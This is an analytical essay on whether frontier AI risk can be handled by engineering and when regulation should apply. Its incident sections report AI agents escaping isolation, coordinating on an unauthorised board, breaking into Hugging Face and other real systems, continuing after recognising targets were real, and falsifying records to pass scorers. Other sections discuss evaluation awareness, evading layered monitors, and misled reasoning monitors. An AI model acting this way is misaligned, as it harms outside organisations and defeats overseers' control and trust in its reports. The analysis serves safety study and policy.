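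In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences will be at real risk. They recall that when computer worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders eventually recovered, partly by using the same automated tools for finding flaws that attackers used. But they complain that the American government is bad at the routine legislation and funding that such defences need. If safety depends on work that institutions often fail to do, the engineering reply is compatible with the default reading.

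### Where the comparison with aircraft is weakest

Aircraft engineers know what an aircraft is for, but frontier developers mostly assess their models before anyone has settled how people will use them. McDermid and colleagues call this *upstream* safety. Carmakers have a standard for assessing a part separately from any particular vehicle, and one of the three researchers worked on such a case, an electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, the whole rear axle, or some mixture. Covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one real design, and a general-purpose model has vastly more possible uses than a motor.

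They also question whether the dangerous capabilities on developers' lists are hazards in the engineering sense. A model that can obtain computing power to run more copies of itself might use it to draw cats or look for signs of cancer. The capability could contribute to many harms, but nobody can judge the risk without knowing where and how the model will run. This supports the claim that safety depends on the surroundings. It also means that for most uses of a frontier model, nobody has yet done the kind of analysis that makes aircraft safe.

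The usual methods of safety engineering may be inadequate for general-purpose AI. Engineers do most safety analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider impossible at the scale and speed of these models. They describe the models as "beyond the ability of established analysis methods to assess". Traditional safety engineering may require unsafe failures to be rarer than one in a million operations or hours of use. Tests of AI models have found that tens of percent of attempts to get round their safeguards succeed. The two rates measure different things, and McDermid and colleagues say that the higher rate might be acceptable in some settings, but developers rarely specify those settings in their frameworks.

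Passing a test is also weak evidence if nobody knows why the system passed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to detect that a doctor had made the diagnosis. In Leveson's terms, the people controlling the system had a wrong picture of it.

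Engineers can correct such mistakes if they get enough chances. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of trials. Frontier AI has moved much faster. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The aviation industry learned from crashes that killed many people but left the industry and its investigators in place. Learning from failure will work for AI accidents of that size, but not for a first failure that nobody could reverse.

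### The arithmetic of layered defence

Because any safeguard can fail, engineers use several. Suppose a company uses three to prevent an AI agent from causing serious harm. It trains the agent to refuse dangerous actions, has a second model check what the agent does, and employs people who can stop it. Suppose also that each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of dangerous actions.

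Now suppose that a single cause defeats every layer at once in 5% of cases. For each layer's total failure rate to stay at 10%, it must also fail independently in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that all *n* layers fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053*ⁿ*.

| Number of layers (all figures invented) | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
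| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

With three layers, the shared cause makes joint failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently, but a tester who examined them one at a time would find the same 10% failure rate in either case. Adding a fourth layer hardly helps, whereas halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce the joint failure rate to about 2.5%. Even three independent layers fall far short of the standards of traditional safety engineering, since a failure rate of one in a million would require six.

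Engineers have long looked for single causes that can make several machines fail together, such as a flood or a loss of cooling. Two computers that run the same software can also make the same mistake at the same moment. McDermid and colleagues expect similar trouble with AI, because two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and a company may build both its agent and the model that checks it from the same base. They are especially doubtful about asking one AI to vouch for the safety of another, which they think is very prone to shared failures unless the two are different models with different training data.

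An AI agent, unlike a flood, might choose when to act. Suppose the three layers are independent and fail together on one task in 1,000. A random fault would get through only if it occurred on one of those tasks. An agent that wanted to do harm, and could tell which tasks they were, would only have to wait for one. The failure rate measured on ordinary tasks would then be a poor estimate of the risk. This is a problem for the idea of control without alignment, because how well the layers work depends partly on what the agent is trying to do.

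The agent also takes a risk, because if it wrongly judges even once that it will get away with something, people may catch it and can then investigate every copy of the same model. Layered defences should therefore work well against systems that are poor at this judgement, but they provide less assurance as systems get better at it.

### What researchers found when they tried to fix and watch models

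Engineers can try to improve an AI system's behaviour as well as contain a system that behaves badly. In OpenAI's own test of overstepping, GPT-6 Astra did better than a weaker model, which showed that behaviour could improve even as capability rose. In August 2026 a study reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated ten alignment failures chosen as targets. If such work holds up, more capable AI could help make AI safer, and safety research might keep pace as models improve. But mitigating a failure doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and success on problems people have already identified is weak evidence that AI can deal with the ones they have missed.

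An apparent improvement can be hard to interpret, as a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research shows. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read rules against deceiving people and reason about them before acting. They then measured how often the models took *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

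Those are large reductions, but after the training the models' reasoning also mentioned more often that someone might be testing them. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so it may explain part of the improvement, though nobody knows exactly how much. The models also still took some covert actions, so the training had not removed the tendency.

Evaluation awareness is an example of a shared cause. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, every test it recognises will make it look safer than it is, and running more such tests won't correct the error.

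Reading a model's reasoning offers a partial check on this. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other models can check those steps for problems. McDermid and colleagues point out that OpenAI read the reasoning of its o1 model and discovered new cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. They add that it is unclear how accurately the written steps reflect what a model is doing.

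This check may be getting weaker. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. So when OpenAI released Astra, which it had classed as "Critical" for hacking, it had less evidence with which to tell good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good. This does not mean Astra behaved worse than earlier models, since a well-behaved model can also be hard to monitor.

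Together, these findings support the view that engineers can improve a model's behaviour, but they offer less support for the view that engineers can tell how much it has improved. Aviation relies on engineers being able to do both.

### A design that leaves out the agent

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to avoid part of the problem by building AI that has no goals in the world. He and his colleagues proposed a design called *Scientist AI* in 2025, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. In Kletz's terms, this is an attempt at inherently safer design.

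Scientist AI would have two main parts, one to come up with theories that could explain the data and one to answer questions using those theories. It would consider several theories at once and give its answers as probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues hope that more computing power would make such a system more accurate, whereas it may make an agent better at exploiting mistakes in its goal.

Bengio and his colleagues also propose using Scientist AI to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. Suppose an agent is about to change the software at a water plant, and Scientist AI has two theories about how the plant works. The first has a 90% chance of being right, and under it the change has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. The second has a 10% chance of being right, and under it the chance of harm is 30%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If the operators had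 set a limit of 1%, the system would block the change, even though the risk under the more likely theory is well below that limit. The figures are invented, but they show why Bengio wants a system that accounts for its own uncertainty.

One objection is that people will want agents anyway. A customer who asks for help with a tax return would often prefer a finished return to a set of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish. They expect the resulting loss of control to discourage companies from going too far. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for this, but the company had designed the model to work more independently, and it released another agent soon afterwards.

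A user could also turn a system that answers questions into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which step would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out each answer. If Scientist AI serves mainly to check agents, the agents still exist, and it is another layer of defence. It may be an unusually valuable layer, because a system trained very differently may be less likely to share the agents' faults.

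The design could still be useful, since scientists who want to know which of several drugs is most promising may not need an agent. If a powerful system of this kind turned out to be safe, "dangerous by its nature" could be true of capable agents but not of capable AI in general. But the proposal doesn't establish that training would produce a system without goals, and developers would still need a way to check.

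### Arguments that nobody can align or verify AI

The engineering reply would fail if safe AI were impossible, as some researchers believe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can't fully predict or understand a system much more intelligent than they are, and so can't guarantee control over it. He also draws on proven limits in computer science. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Later results extended this to most questions about what programs do.

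Turing's theorem and related results rule out a general method that would work for every program, but they don't prevent engineers from checking particular programs. A program that prints one word and then ends will clearly stop, for example. Engineers can choose to build programs that they know how to check, as they already do for some safety-critical software. Frontier models are trained without regard to whether anyone can verify them. This is a serious practical problem, but Turing's theorem doesn't make it permanent.

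The argument from unpredictability is also weaker than it looks. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can confidently predict that the champion will win. Similarly, if people had good reason to trust a system's goals, they might be able to predict an acceptable result without predicting each step. The dispute is about whether they could ever have such a reason. Yampolskiy is most persuasive when he denies that anyone can guarantee safety, but nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either. To support the necessity reading, he would have to show that the remaining risk must always be too high to accept.

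The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a different argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A model might learn to tell people the truth, or it might learn to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at a particular moment, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the evidence up to that moment, so Arvan concludes that no test can show which one the model has learned. His example used 1 January 2026, which has passed, but the argument works with any later date.

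Arvan argues that researchers can never reliably tell from tests whether a model is aligned, because there are endless possible situations and endless rules of this kind. No model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would behave if it did.

His reasoning would apply to many things people reasonably trust. Every successful test of a bridge fits the theory that the bridge is sound, but also the theory that it will stay sound until a certain date and then collapse. Engineers ignore the second theory because they understand steel and know of nothing that would make it change on that date. Having endless theories that fit the tests doesn't make the bad ones likely. Belrose and Pope found the same weakness in counting arguments.

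Arvan's point is stronger if it rests on the fact that some models seem to recognise tests. In the OpenAI and Apollo experiment, this affected their behaviour, so there is a specific reason to worry that a model's good behaviour might not last. There is no such reason with the bridge, because steel can't detect a test. This is a reason to take the worry seriously and to look for evidence inside the model as well as in its answers. Arvan thinks studying a model's inner workings faces the same problem, because researchers can only examine it in some situations. He is right that such evidence won't be conclusive, but it could still make one theory much more likely than another.

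Arvan himself doesn't conclude that AI must be unacceptably dangerous. He thinks people could get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI as they do from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's outside controls than to the necessity reading. It also has the same problem as those controls, because deterrence works only on someone who cares about the penalty and expects to be caught.

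### Amodei's confidence and Mowshowitz's reply

Amodei gave his own version of the engineering reply on 30 November 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and also on how societies govern it. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but says the right choices can make them very small.

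Amodei thinks those choices take time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model from November until January 2027 to better protect the weights and improve alignment. The company says it will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by then. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and plans to move more than 100 others. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

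Amodei also proposes that a company that finishes a more capable model should have to wait before using it to improve the next one. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he compares this delay to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction, and says it would give people time for more safety tests. Anthropic is trying a 14-day delay, though Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. The comparison is good in that both the delay and the control rod slow a process that feeds on itself. But reactor engineers can calculate how far to insert a control rod, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate how long the delay should be.

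Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, calls Amodei's position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that in practice safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will be enough for much more powerful systems. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Anthropic believes it can build such systems safely.

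He also thinks Amodei has to believe this, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. The company calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which it builds frontier AI responsibly, which pressures rivals to copy its practices. Mowshowitz replies that the strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei's stake in the conclusion is a reason to examine it carefully, but doesn't make it false.

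Mowshowitz is right that the reply lacks an argument that developers can make the risks very small. The risks do depend on developers' choices, but that would be true even if the best possible choices only reduced the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 20%. Anthropic's delays and staff transfers show that it is making an effort, but not that the effort works. Mowshowitz mostly points out this gap, though, and doesn't show that careful engineering would fail.

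Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect the company to realise this in time. Even a company that fully intended to keep its word might realise this too late, because it would have to rely on tests that its models may recognise as tests and on monitoring the models' reasoning, which has become harder, at OpenAI at least.

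## Finding where in a model's life harm can begin

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. If so, a law that requires only a test just before release would miss some of the danger. The paper accepts that such a test suits products whose main danger is to the customer, such as toys and medical devices. Crash-testing a new car design before it is sold is also early enough, because a car that never leaves the test track endangers hardly anyone outside.

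METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release: someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues goals nobody intended. A fourth has become more pressing since METR wrote, because developers now use unreleased models to help build more capable ones.

| Route to harm | When it can begin | Would a check just before release catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | As soon as training produces a useful model | No. A thief may already have the file, and a model that fails the check is still worth stealing |
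| Misuse by insiders | When staff or outside testers get access | Only if they get access after the check |
| The model's own actions | During training | It may reveal a tendency, but it comes too late for anything the model has already done |
| Building a more capable successor | When the developer starts to use the model for research | No. The successor gets its own check, but later |

METR wants companies to keep testing models before release, which can stop customers from misusing them. It also wants companies to test earlier, at the latest before staff use a model widely, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

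### Theft of a model nobody has released

A thief who copies a model's weights can use it before release, without the developer's filters or monitoring. METR adds that a thief might instead take the developer's training methods and use them to build another model. A check before release does little to prevent either theft, because it measures what the model can do but doesn't secure the weights or the training methods. If the company withholds a model because it is too good at hacking, it still has the weights, and criminal hackers would want them for that same ability.

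Testing can help indirectly, since a company that knows a model's capabilities can decide how closely to guard it. The tests have to start during training to serve that purpose. METR also concedes that secrecy gives some protection, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they haven't heard of.

Incidents in 2026 give some idea of how outsiders try to gain unauthorized access. A small group reportedly used an outside vendor's systems to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relays this from Bloomberg and adds that the access began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that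 let them run public models at its expense, and that in May others had searched its systems for a way in. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Both cases show that a model is exposed to theft through the firms around its developer as well as through the developer itself, but nobody is known to have copied any weights in either one.

Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft, since the weights are worth a great deal to them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. No law governing the release of models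 prompted these changes. Still, a company that weighs the cost of security against its own losses has no particular reason to count the harm a stolen model would do to everyone else.

### Misuse by people with inside access

Someone inside the company may not have to trick a model into helping, because developers sometimes keep "helpful-only" versions trained never to refuse a request. METR gives the example of a helpful-only image generator that staff could use to make photorealistic pictures of any scene. The public would have no reason to distrust the pictures because they wouldn't know that such pictures were possible.

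METR thinks employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI. A check before release would come too late to prevent misuse by staff who had already been using the model for months. A check before internal use would tell the company what kind of model it was giving its employees, but the company would still have to limit who could run the model and record what they did with it.

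Some people with inside access are not employees. Anthropic gives outside testers and some early customers versions with weaker safeguards against hacking, because it is hard to measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such versions before release to commit to a set of precautions. It is also building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running poorly guarded agents.

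Those controls are aimed at carelessness, not deliberate misuse by employees. The main incidents of 2026 didn't involve such misuse, but that is only weak reassurance, because in most cases only the employer would be in a position to notice it. For now, the case that harm can begin this way rests on how easy the misuse would be.

### Models that help to build their successors

A model can add to the danger without harming anyone itself if it helps its developer build a more dangerous model sooner. Good described this process, and METR has tried to measure how far it has gone at one company.

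METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

METR published a longer study alongside the review. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

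The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Acceleration isn't harmful in itself, since a company could use the time saved for safety work. But the finding matters for where a rule should apply, because the speed-up is hard to see from outside. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

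Suppose a developer never releases model A but uses it to design model B, which it tests and then sells. The developer tests B only after A has finished its work. If A introduced a fault into B's training, the tests will catch it only if the testers know how to find it. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to allow time for tests between the two stages.

### Why a trained model is hard to take back

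A company can reverse many of its decisions about a model. If it withdraws the model from customers, they can no longer misuse it, and if it stops using the model internally, the risk from that use ends. METR points out that training is different because once the weights exist, someone could steal them, even if the company never trains or runs the model again.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he argues that this will be much harder once a catastrophically dangerous model exists.

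His first reason is that training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few. If "a few" means eight, the training run needs between 1,250 and 12,500 times as many chips as one running copy. To prevent training, an inspector has to watch a limited number of very large data centres, but to prevent the finished model from running, the inspector would have to find every cluster of eight.

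The same ratio lets the developer copy the model quickly. When training ends, the 100,000 chips become free, and on these figures they could be split into 12,500 clusters, each running the model. Thousands of copies of a model with a dangerous ability can therefore be running soon after training, before the model is released.

Barnett's second reason is that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem. Developers train a frontier model as many copies on different chips and save numerous snapshots, called checkpoints, along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. So a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival. The rival would have to assume that a copy survived, and might keep its own.

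That argument is about proof between parties who distrust each other, and it is weaker in other settings. If a company deletes all its copies in good faith, it removes most of the risk, whether or not anyone can verify the deletion. Having the weights also doesn't guarantee the ability to do great damage with them. Barnett notes that some capabilities may appear only when a model runs for a long time on a lot of hardware, and a thief with one small cluster couldn't run it that way. OpenAI's agents used an enormous amount of computing in July.

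Barnett's conclusion is also limited to catastrophically dangerous models. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to build another that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. He admits that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training it, so a government that followed his advice would have to stop some training runs that would have produced harmless models. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely dangerous models are, which the hardware figures don't help to estimate.

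### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

When METR wrote its analysis, the idea that a model might cause harm by itself before release was mostly a prediction, but the events of 2026 provide evidence for it.

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents in these training runs were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this late that month, but the people who dealt with a security incident in early July didn't realise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

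On 8 July OpenAI restarted its tests of hacking ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, most importantly copies of one of its internal research models, and told each to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. Some of the tasks were impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

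Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised and posted more than 70,000 messages and files to it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and obtained limited private data and credentials. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

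The agents were trying to pass the test. Many already had the answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents found the answer, so the attack gained them nothing. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, always on a small scale.

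Some agents noted in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and left the board, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had hesitated over an unauthorised step went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message, which it treated as permission.

OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights, delayed some training and extended its monitoring to more of its research. Platformer points out that no rule required the company to publish so much detail. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

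### Anthropic's breaches and the cases that followed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. That was false, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests.

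- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. It did so in four separate runs, and in all four its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. It carried on each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
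- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months before the company found out. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

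The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests. According to Anthropic, the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. These testers had given the model internet access deliberately.

Less serious cases came out in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on other people's servers, submitted real forms or bypassed restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that one case arose in ordinary internal use, when Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database for an Anthropic researcher without paying the fee.

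Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did no damage, but Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The police department called that delay unacceptable.

| Model | Had the company released it? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | No, and it never meant to | Led the attack on Hugging Face |
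| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Broke into outside systems |
| Anthropic's internal research model | No | Broke into one company's application |
| Another unreleased Anthropic research model | No | Submitted a real government form |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Probably not, since Anthropic runs such tests before release | Broke into a company each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A commercial model, run here without its usual safeguards | Copied private data from Hugging Face |
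| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Sent police a false tip |

In these cases, whether a model had been released mattered less than who was running it and with what safeguards. The companies themselves were running even the commercial models, in tests or on example tasks, and in the serious cases they ran them without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not extended its strongest protections to all of its internal tests. A model can therefore be more dangerous inside the company than when customers use it.

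Anthropic's breaches also show a weakness in a law that relies on testing before release, because they happened during such tests. The UK institute's case shows that moving the tests to a public body doesn't remove this weakness.

The worst incidents came from two companies' hacking tests, but others happened outside those tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 incidents from across the big AI companies. In some of them agents did things their users hadn't wanted, and in others they escaped from a test or falsified their results.

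### The case that these were engineering failures

People who think safety depends on how a system is built and used can point to much of this record, because the tests were run under conditions in which an engineer would expect an accident. The agents had been instructed to hack. Some of the tasks had no solution, and the companies had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's tests were also connected to the internet by mistake and did not limit where the model could look.

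The companies' later experiments support this view. OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise computer systems during such tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. It also believes that its existing monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, if they had been running on the agents' tests. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail.

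Engineers can also look for the causes of this behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. Anthropic tested a similar idea by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. In the spring, Anthropic had checked its own training environments and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating.

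That experiment fits the engineering view, because a company can repair faulty training. It also traces the problem to development. A company that first looked for such a tendency just before release would find it, if at all, after the model had spent months acquiring it.

### Evidence that the models were also at fault

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. According to Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it made a similar claim in a letter to Congress and later walked it back. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

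Anthropic reached this conclusion by rerunning parts of the transcripts with small changes. When the signs of a real internet were clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to correct, and attacked much less often after Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the research model that stopped by itself, but that model continued in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

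These results weaken the claim that the false information in the instructions explains everything. A careful person who was told a building was an empty film set would still stop if they heard voices inside.

The incidents also exposed weaknesses in two of the protections that the engineering view relies on. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The same error misled both the agent and the monitor, and shared causes of failure like this make layered defences less reliable.

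OpenAI's case is harder to blame on carelessness than Anthropic's. Nobody had left a connection open, and OpenAI had tested the isolation that its agents bypassed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Poor engineering and the models' own tendencies probably both contributed to these incidents. Proper safeguards would very likely have prevented most of the damage, and models with better judgement would have done less of it even without safeguards. Which explanation is better may not matter much for deciding where rules should apply, because either way the failures happened inside the companies, before release.

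### What the incidents cannot show about more capable systems

None of these models is known to have pursued a goal beyond its task. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of other goals, coordination between agents or attempts to avoid oversight. The agents at OpenAI did coordinate, and some falsified records, but they did so to pass a test. So the incidents are not examples of the AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, one that seeks power for its own purposes.

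OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is a small illustration of instrumental convergence. But the agents started from a hacking test, where access and credentials are the obvious things to look for, so an agent that writes marketing copy might never do the same.

It is also impossible to tell from these results how likely a model is to behave like this. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the same model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Neither figure is the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the first includes a great many runs with nothing to draw the model outside the exercise, and the second comes from a simulation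 designed to do that.

The trend across models is also hard to interpret. In the same simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. That may mean that more capable models are becoming better behaved, but these two took the actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, where a model might behave better because it knew the harm was real, or might again convince itself that it wasn't.

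Everything known about 2026 also comes from incidents that somebody found. The agents left tens of thousands of messages, and most of the agents wrote out their reasoning in words investigators could read. Even so, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the attack, and Anthropic took several months to find some of its breaches. A more capable system that tried to stay hidden might leave much less evidence. But companies now search for such behaviour far more thoroughly than they did in the spring, and the limited damage so far is not a reliable basis for estimating whether better concealment or better searching will matter more.

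## Choosing whether rules should cover development, release or use

Many dangerous things are regulated mainly after they have been developed. Chainsaw safety law, for example, mostly covers the finished saw and the people who use it, because a saw can't injure anyone while it is still a design. Fireworks factories, however, need a licence because fireworks can explode before anyone buys them. People who believe that powerful AI is dangerous by its nature often conclude that governments should regulate its development, but that conclusion also depends on whether AI can cause harm before it is released.

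To get from "AI is dangerous" to "govern its development", someone has to add three premises:

- Harm can begin before release, or nobody can undo it afterwards.
- Control during development costs less than later control, or works better.
- Governments can enforce it.

Each premise is true of some harms and false of others.

### Whether the harm starts early enough

Most product safety rules are based on the assumption that a product endangers the public only once it reaches them. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that this assumption fails for advanced AI, which could do serious harm while its developer is still building and testing it. He had to rely on predictions and small examples, such as an AI player that got a huge score by triggering a bug in a video game. His claim about harm during testing has had much better support since the break-ins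 of 2026.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, takes the opposite view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He points out that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers. He concludes that developing one can't be harmful, because it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

That is true of a file that nobody runs, but developers run their models constantly while they build them, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training. Those agents were in use by Howard's definition. A law on "use" could cover them if it counted the developer's own use. So the incidents support rules on what a company lets its models do internally, whether lawmakers call them rules on development or on use. They don't by themselves support a limit on how capable a model may become.

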